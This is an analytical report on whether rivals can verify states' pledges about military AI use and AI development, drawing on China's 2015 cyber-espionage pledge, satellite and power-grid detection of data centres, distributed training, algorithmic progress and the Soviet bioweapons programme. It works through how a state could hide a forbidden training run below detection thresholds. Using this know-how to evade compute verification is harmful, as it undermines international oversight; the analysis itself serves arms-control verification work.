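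To measure what changed, FireEye reviewed its records from early 2013 to mid-2016 on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports 262 successful intrusions in all, with more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that when the results appeared, private security executives and government advisers said China seemed to be keeping its word.

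It is difficult to credit the pledge with the whole fall, because by July 2015, two months before the announcement, the monthly figure was already more than 40 per cent below its April 2014 level. FireEye attributed the earlier decline to several causes. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for their own purposes. Researchers had also publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the United States had indicted the five officers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also links the indictment to the decline. In FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye analyst Will Glass said the Chinese were "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage, not giving it up.

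A second large drop came at about the time of the pledge. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, FireEye's chart shows fewer than ten intrusions a month from autumn 2015. The pledge may have contributed, but newspapers had also been reporting since the end of August that Washington was preparing sanctions. China may have made the pledge and reduced the hacking for the same reason, in which case the pledge announced a change of policy rather than causing it.

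FireEye's totals are also an imperfect measure of compliance. They count attacks on public bodies, which the pledge allowed, together with attacks on companies. They include only what FireEye could detect, mostly from its customers' networks and its investigations. FireEye thought Chinese operations were becoming more refined, so some of the fall may have occurred because hackers had learned to hide better.

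Theft from companies may well have continued. FireEye saw 13 China-based groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Lawfare mentions semiconductor firms and an American healthcare organisation among the victims. These intrusions did not by themselves prove a breach of the pledge, because investigators would also have had to show that the Chinese government supported the hackers and meant to help Chinese businesses. A spy with military aims might copy the same files from a chipmaker as one stealing for a business.

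In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking, which allegedly continued into 2018, violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the charge. The charges came more than three years after the pledge, though American agencies probably knew of some of the intrusions much earlier.

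Many later complaints about Chinese hacking did not concern the pledge. In Lima in 2024 Biden raised cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which a promise about commercial theft does not cover. In its account of the meeting, China said no evidence supports the claim of "cyberattacks from China". In November 2026 Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, but a model's country of origin does not show who used it or whether any government approved.

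Over time, rivals can therefore learn something about compliance with a use pledge, even if they miss most breaches. In this case the hackers had many victims, the victims' computers held much of the evidence, and private companies made money by examining it. A pledge about military decisions would produce far fewer cases, and most of the evidence would be on the accused state's computers.

### Preparation as a warning sign

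The argument that a state can break a use pledge without building anything applies almost perfectly to hacking, because hackers can switch from permitted spying to forbidden theft without buying anything or moving anyone. Armies are slower, because a military that wants AI to direct strikes has to connect the model to sensors and weapons, issue the equipment to units, write procedures and train crews. It will normally also want to hold exercises before it trusts the system in a war. Other states may see some of this preparation through satellites, intercepted communications, procurement notices or published doctrine.

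Rivals can probably learn the most from military exercises. Observers could estimate how many operators control a group of drones, how quickly the group reacts to a new target, and whether it keeps attacking when its radio links are silent. Two people supervising five hundred drones in a fast attack cannot examine each target. A rival that saw this could learn that the state is preparing to fight with very little human involvement, perhaps years before it does so.

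Preparation is not a breach, however, and the state can say it is studying how to defend itself against such weapons. China's cyber forces illustrate the difficulty. FireEye notes that a Chinese strategy document published in December 2013 described specialised network warfare forces. On 31 December 2015, three months after the pledge on commercial theft, Xi's reorganisation of the army put cyber operations on the same level as its other branches. Foreign governments could learn about China's military capabilities from these public changes, but the pledge did not limit those capabilities, and the changes did not reveal whether anyone planned to steal from companies.

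A state may also secretly prepare to break its pledge. Cleobury observes that everyone would notice a nuclear or anti-satellite test, but other states might not notice a state building up its ability to conduct one in the hope of abandoning its moratorium later. AI makes secret preparation easier because crews can rehearse in simulators, and a commander may be able to change a setting so that a system no longer requires permission. If the equipment is already in service for permitted use, the state could need to do very little more to break its pledge.

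A state could also drift out of compliance over months without anyone deciding to break the pledge. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may erode human oversight. An officer who begins by checking every recommended target may check fewer as the system proves reliable, and after a year may approve them all without looking. CNAS (2021) describes a related worry among Chinese and American scholars that AI could make combat too fast for people to control. Some Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

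Gradual change gives outsiders more time to detect a breach, but little more evidence of one. The officer still sits at the screen and presses the button, so even an inspector in the room might think the state was keeping its pledge. The government itself may not know that the pledge is being broken. It could find out by measuring how long officers spend on each decision and how often they reject the system's advice, but it would have to collect these figures deliberately, and outsiders would see them only if it were willing to share them.

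Finally, a breach discovered only through its effects may still warn the victim of the next one. A company that discovers stolen files can fix the vulnerability and tell others what to look for. If the first misuse does limited damage and the state responsible plans a long campaign, the victim still learns of the campaign early. Such a warning helps little where one act could be decisive, as with nuclear weapons. Its value also depends on how quickly the victim can respond.

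### Punishment after the breach

If a state cannot stop a breach in time, it can threaten to punish it afterwards. The threat works by changing what a leader expects before deciding. A leader who cares only about expected gains will hold back if:

chance that the victim notices × chance that it identifies the culprit × chance that it proves the forbidden use of AI × penalty > gain from the breach

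Suppose the leader sees a 90 per cent chance that the victim will notice the act, an 80 per cent chance that it will identify the culprit if it notices, and a 20 per cent chance that AI use will be proved if it does both. The overall chance of punishment is then about 14 per cent, so the penalty would have to be about seven times the gain to deter the leader. If the chance of proving AI use were also 80 per cent, a penalty less than twice the gain would be enough.

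The 2015 episode is the best evidence here that threats can influence such conduct. In April of that year, Obama gave his government power to freeze the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks. A week before Xi's visit in September, Obama said the United States was preparing measures to show that it was not just "mildly upset". FireEye concluded that American actions may have led Beijing to reconsider how it conducted its operations, although many Americans had doubted those actions would have any effect. Washington could make these threats without perfect proof of each theft because it was responding to a pattern it had watched for years, and it could offer to hold back if the pattern changed.

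An accuser may still have trouble making the threat credible. Publishing its evidence can show the other state which networks or people to silence, but withholding it makes a denial easier to believe. The accuser's own record also matters. FireEye describes how Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance drew attention away from Chinese hacking and weakened Washington's position just as Obama was preparing to confront Xi.

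A state that suffers an armed attack can retaliate for the attack itself, without proving that AI was used. States already threaten such retaliation, so a pledge about AI adds little to deterrence here. It could add more where a state takes a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, such as giving a machine control of weapons in peacetime. But with no attack to respond to, rivals would have to prove what happened inside that state's command system.

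The threat of punishment also does little to deter a leader who expects the forbidden use to win a war, or who is already fighting the states that would impose the penalty. It does even less to directly prevent accidents and the gradual loss of oversight, because no leader weighs the penalty beforehand. It might still help indirectly if governments supervise their machines more closely because they expect others to hold them responsible.

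## What building and training leave for outsiders to see

Outsiders can often see signs of a large breach of a development pledge a year or more before the training run ends. These signs mainly show how much computing the state could do, and rarely what it is computing. They are much weaker for smaller sites.

### Chips

Chips can give the earliest warning, because outsiders can estimate a country's chip output before the factories produce it, based on the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Epoch AI used this approach to project the output of Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. It found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A rival can make such an estimate without anyone's consent, years before anyone trains a model on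 the chips. But the estimate gives only an upper limit on the total output of a company or country.

Sales records come later and are more specific. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is so loose that sales records alone cannot rule out an enormous secret project.

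Outsiders may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 per cent of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates that figure to November 2025, and it is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so the earlier figure was not the limit of what outsiders could find. However, most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put building permits online. A state with a secret programme would publish less.

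Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. In their low-tech version, the state declares its chips, then inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip also went straight into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

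A rival acting alone can do only part of this. It may get export records from chipmakers in its own territory or an ally's, but a state that makes its own chips also keeps the sales records. Where sales data are available, they usually give a few months' notice before the chips are installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between sale and installation.

### Construction

Outsiders can follow construction by satellite without the host's consent, often for more than a year. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but show when builders clear land and put up walls. Sharper commercial images show roofs, generators and cooling equipment.

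Satellite images also let outsiders check a builder's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 its developer, Khazna, said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. The steel frame was nearing completion only around August. By then Khazna had postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026, so a rival that believed the original announcement would have expected the computing capacity more than a year too early.

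Finding a data centre is harder than following its progress. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and analysts normally start with a news report, a permit or a company statement. Epoch AI found one group of Amazon buildings after reading that they were somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and then searching images of the county for cleared land. Intelligence services can presumably search much more widely, but how well they do so is not public.

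### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia illustrates how much open sources can reveal about a rival. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Two more were operating by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects a fourth in December 2026 and a fifth in February 2028. A rival watching from the start would have had well over a year's notice before the site could train anything.

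To estimate how much computing the site can do, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, relied mainly on its cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and most large data centres have machinery on the roof or beside the building to remove it. Analysts identify the type of machinery, count the units and measure the fans. They then calculate the power available to the computers:

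computer power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Analysts then calculate the number of chips by dividing the computers' power by the amount each chip and its supporting hardware need.

The cooling equipment also suggested which buildings house powerful AI chips. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so it probably does not house such chips. Cottier and Bye estimated that the four completed buildings elsewhere could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. They could also tell that some buildings were running, because one image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower and the fans in another had coloured ghosts, which indicate movement.

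The photographs do not show what kind of chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips began operating four months after they were sold. They estimated that the three working buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That range makes a large difference to how long a training run would take. If the chips performed like H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, but it would need nearly twelve weeks at the lower end of the range and three at the upper end. The estimate is good enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site, but a rival could not use it to predict when a particular run would end. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than nine hours, so once the site is open, its construction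 gives no further warning of runs that size.

Epoch AI's cooling model seems fairly reliable. In principle it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its estimates came to between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. The larger problem for a rival is that part of the evidence about Horinger came from Chinese sources. Huawei's documents described the servers, and a local government announcement helped date the fourth building. Analysts would know less about a site whose owner published nothing.

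### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method of enforcement loses its effectiveness its "enforcement breaking point". They find that tracking new chips and monitoring known facilities remain workable at fairly low thresholds, while finding hidden facilities does not. A smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with. Their estimates are as follows:

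| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

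The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection is based on one public study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in images. The program identified every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that the limit assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they think outsiders cannot completely rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to keep secret.

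How well satellites can help check a pledge depends on how much compute it allows for training. A site with 10,000 H100s, again running at 40 per cent of their peak, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months and 10²⁷ FLOP in eight years. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could give a rival reasonable confidence that no single hidden site was breaking the highest of these limits, but almost no confidence about the lowest. Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, even a pledge that rivals can check today may become less useful.

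### Electricity

A large data centre's power supply is partly visible from above. In Memphis, Tennessee, the American company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but photographs taken from an aircraft in early 2025 showed 35. Outsiders can prove a breach this way, by counting equipment, when the limit is clear. But a rival state, unlike the people who commissioned this flight, would need a foreign government's permission to enter its airspace.

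A site's actual electricity use is harder to learn, because grid companies hold the records. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examined what inspectors could find if they had those records for the whole United States. He began with a site of 16 H100s, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Each chip and its share of the server use about one kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60 per cent. The site therefore draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some twenty American households.

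Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent.

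The power required for the largest training runs is hard to miss. Parshall calculates that a state would need about 20,000 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic, to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. At a single site, they would draw about 32 megawatts, more than three times the satellite limit.

Parshall chose two years as the longest run worth starting under a strict international agreement that slows progress everywhere. Someone who waited for better chips and methods could overtake a longer run. At current rates of progress, he puts the limit at about four and a half months. To complete 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, a state would need around 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts. A state that breaks a unilateral pledge while other countries keep advancing may therefore need a larger and more visible site than one that breaks a worldwide ban. But a state that wants a model for a particular military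 purpose might accept a slower run.

The difficult cases are smaller sites that grid records cannot clearly identify. Parshall estimates how many places inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site used for a forbidden run. If there are k such sites, and every visit to one succeeds, the inspectors must visit this share of the candidates:

share = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

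Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could each house a group of 16 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such groups, so inspectors would have to visit 2.3 per cent of the sites. Over two years, that is fewer than 3,000 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, they would need about 40,000.

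All this depends on access that a rival can get only with the host's consent. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the readings from the grid and from customers' meters, and he leaves out electricity generated off the grid. He is mainly concerned with private companies that try to evade their own government. When the government itself is the suspect, it can control both the records and the inspectors' access.

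### Staff

The people who build and run a data centre can reveal things that photographs can't. A researcher may know what a training run is for before it begins, and a single credible report could give a rival months of warning. Even a small project involves many people. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 130 sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

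Intelligence services can try to recruit such people without the host's consent. Formal interviews require its consent, and whistleblowers are much more likely to come forward if the law protects them. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, and that states could use them to check many different promises. Baker and colleagues are less sure. A rival cannot rely on staff to warn it, because their silence may mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody has reported the problem.

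### Training spread over many sites

Outsiders can find large training projects partly because developers have usually put all the chips close together. In conventional training, every chip works on the same version of the model, and the chips exchange updates after each batch of data. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange their changes only periodically. The groups need to communicate much less, so they can be far apart.

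*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between training across several data centres and decentralised training, which can pool many smaller clusters. Linking several huge data centres does not make them harder to see, but a rival may no longer be able to judge the largest possible training run from the size of the largest building. Pooling small clusters is a more serious problem, because each one may fall below the size that satellites can detect.

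*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using groups of chips on different continents. Those models are small by current standards, and researchers do not know whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. The warning is still serious for pledges with low limits, because a state could break them without matching the largest data centres.

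Parshall's results suggest that spreading training across more sites also has drawbacks, because more workers know about the project and inspectors have more chances to find a site. These drawbacks matter most to someone hiding from a government with inspectors and grid data. They help a foreign rival with only satellites and spies much less. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because a state breaking an agreement would have a strong reason to divide up its training.

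### Knowing what a data centre is doing

A rival that finds every large data centre learns how much computing the state can do, but not what the computing is for. Cottier and Bye believe that Horinger serves a variety of users, and its servers suit both training and inference. Rental deals are often secret, so a rival may not know which company is using a building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme requiring suppliers to identify their customers, because the US government otherwise cannot know how China is using compute.

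Baker and colleagues show how much more a rival would have to establish. They assume that a state declares its large AI data centres and what it has done with them. A verifier then has to confirm four things:

- the state really did the training and other work it declared
- that work complied with the rules
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work
- the state has no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips

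A state that wants to cheat will probably choose the method the verifier is worst at detecting, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that method. Satellite images and sales records mainly help find undeclared data centres, and Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement even for that purpose. Excellent monitoring of buildings would do little to stop a state from running a forbidden job in a known data centre.

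A verifier could learn more from equipment inside a data centre. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls with each round of calculation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to distinguish training from declared inference in simulated data centres. The method needs only a modest power meter that takes at least two readings a second, but the meter has to be at the facility, so the host would have to allow it. The readings would show that training was taking place, but not what the model was for.

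A state that makes a unilateral pledge usually doesn't declare its data centres or the work done in them, so its rivals have no list to compare with their satellite images and no account of the work to check. They can look for large facilities and estimate their capacity, which is part of the fourth task that Baker and colleagues describe. The other three tasks remain undone, as does the search for small sites.

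How easily a rival can detect a breach depends on what the state has promised. If it promised not to open any new data centre above 100 megawatts, a rival could probably discover a breach during construction, without anyone's help. If it promised not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival could show that Horinger has enough chips to train one in about five weeks. But Huawei's customers may have good commercial reasons to use those chips, and running cooling fans would not show whether the chips were training a prohibited model or answering questions from the public.

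## Development pledges whose breach is hard to see

Rivals can watch a state build a large data centre because its size and heavy power use make it visible. They have found it much harder to check limits on building some other weapons. A state can also make its AI more capable in several ways that need little new hardware.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

International law first restrained biological weapons through a use pledge. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). On 25 November 1969, without waiting for any other country, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine itself to defensive research. Bidgood and Revill write that the country began destroying the stocks in July 1971,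 with wide press coverage, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

In the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, states pledged never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for verification. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to slides by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, published by the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019). A state that suspected a breach could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

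By then Soviet leaders had decided to build a new biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The programme would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. KGB officers told its scientists that the Americans were still doing the same kind of work. The Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons sites in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews suggesting that the Soviet military would not have believed the United States whatever it did to prove its case.

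According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. The authorities also told most employees a cover story. At the virus institute Vector, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive, although one senior scientist thought anybody could have guessed.

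The breach lasted 17 years, from the date the convention took effect until President Boris Yeltsin's decree ending the programme in April 1992. Leitenberg counts 18 years of successful cheating in his slides, and Zilinskas counts more than 20 years of violation, apparently because they start counting earlier.

Western governments had suspicions for much of that time. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the first report came six months later, from a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then knew where to look in the satellite images and intercepted signals they already had from that spring, and they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound.

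The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that in March 1980 the agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident had involved weapons stocks but not that anyone was still producing weapons there.

The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told the Senate in 1989 that it supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after leading visits to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. His study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. But he thought the amount released was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention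 allows. Fifteen years after the accident, which killed dozens of people, experts still disagreed about whether it proved a breach.

Defectors revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989 (March, according to Zilinskas) and described the size of the programme and its work on genetically engineered germs. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) describes what followed. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990, and the Soviet foreign minister prepared a reply that said "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Yeltsin admitted the breach to President George Bush in February 1992, and Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected later that year. Wampler and Blanton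 note that the American accusations of the 1980s had understated the programme.

How easily rivals can see a breach depends on the technology, not on the type of pledge. The Biological Weapons Convention was a development pledge, and rivals found its breach hard to see because germs grow in equipment that has ordinary medical uses. The pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests works as a use pledge, and rivals would find a breach of it far easier to see because a missile that hits a satellite scatters debris that other states can track.

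The lack of inspections also helped the Soviet Union, and Leitenberg concludes that without verification a state can cheat on such a treaty for many years. But the inspections of the early 1990s were inconclusive. Russia ended them by demanding matching access to American facilities and long talks about procedure.

### Better training methods

Research on training methods is probably the AI activity most like secret biological research, since it takes skilled people, ordinary-looking offices and some equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued the innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute each innovation took to develop. About half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents of hardware, or less than about 10²¹ FLOP in total operations. Eight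 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would perform that many operations in under four days.

Such research can save a great deal of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took 30.8 million hours on better chips but performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but there are other examples. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam.

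Researchers summarise these gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Their estimates vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5.
- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 for modern models.
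- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, his includes post-training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches 60 by averaging across levels of capability, or 16 by taking the median level.

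Suppose that in December 2026 a state promises never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at the limit produces a model as good as today's methods would produce with

10²⁶ × rᵗ FLOP

Matching today's 10²⁶ FLOP model also takes fewer chips each year. At present it would take about 29,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak. After three years the position would be as follows:

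| Yearly factor | A run at the limit matches a present-day run of | H100s needed to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,700 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,100 |
| 10 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 29 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, then in three years the state could keep its promise to the letter and still train a model that would need 27 times the permitted compute today. A project that now needs a site about three times the minimum size that satellites can reliably find would fit in a building with as much cooling equipment as a hotel. If the yearly factor were 60, a single H100 could do the same work in two weeks. That seems hard to believe, which is a reason not to project the highest estimates three years ahead.

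The state could lower its limit every year to compensate, but a lower limit restricts more civilian work and is harder for rivals to check. Chips also become cheaper, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. This makes a secret run more affordable, though it does not weaken a limit stated in FLOP.

There is good reason to doubt that small secret teams could produce gains on this scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The exact share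 is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from such small runs to ones of 10²³ FLOP.

If the finding holds, researchers with eight chips could invent a valuable method without knowing how valuable it was. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that they would have to test it at many scales, and the larger tests would be easier to notice. But Ho thinks most of the measured progress comes from better data. A state can improve its data without running a large experiment each time.

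### Getting more from an existing model

A state that already has a capable model can train it further. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. The same page reports that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved results on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did. The gap Kaplan found between GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, is one such gain.

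Developers publish little about post-training, so how much compute each of these gains requires is uncertain. The best-known small case is DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute. A state with access to a foreign model could use this technique, called distillation, to copy the model's abilities without a large training run.

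A state that steals a model's weights gets its full capability without having to train it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster that size has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold such a model, but it could serve only a limited number of users. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies would still need a data centre, though it could use one it already had.

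Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. This makes a pledge to destroy a model much weaker than a pledge to destroy missiles, which inspectors can count and watch being cut up.

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation when it is used, for example by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. This does not breach a limit on training, and it uses chips the state already has, which are getting more productive. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rival that only counted chips would have missed more than a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

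A given result also takes less computation each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year for open models (90 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). If the computation needed falls at the same rate, work that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 30 in three years. Barnett thinks that reaching dangerous levels of ability this way may still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring under a treaty. Under a unilateral pledge, nobody would be monitoring those clusters from the inside.

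### Checking limits on research

Better methods weaken limits on compute, so some proposals would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help states check such restrictions. It sorts them into four groups and ranks them only within each group, based on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

| Target | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last | Does it need the host's consent? |
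|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations | Not for whistleblowers or intelligence gathering; yes for formal interviews and searches |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of their code | Controlled workplaces | Yes, for almost all |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models | Yes |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI systems that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secret | Not when a state secures its own laboratories; yes when it wants to limit a rival's |

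Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. These five include educating researchers and having leaders declare publicly that secret AI projects are a serious offence. Monitoring chip factories does not always require the host's consent, because some factories are outside its territory.

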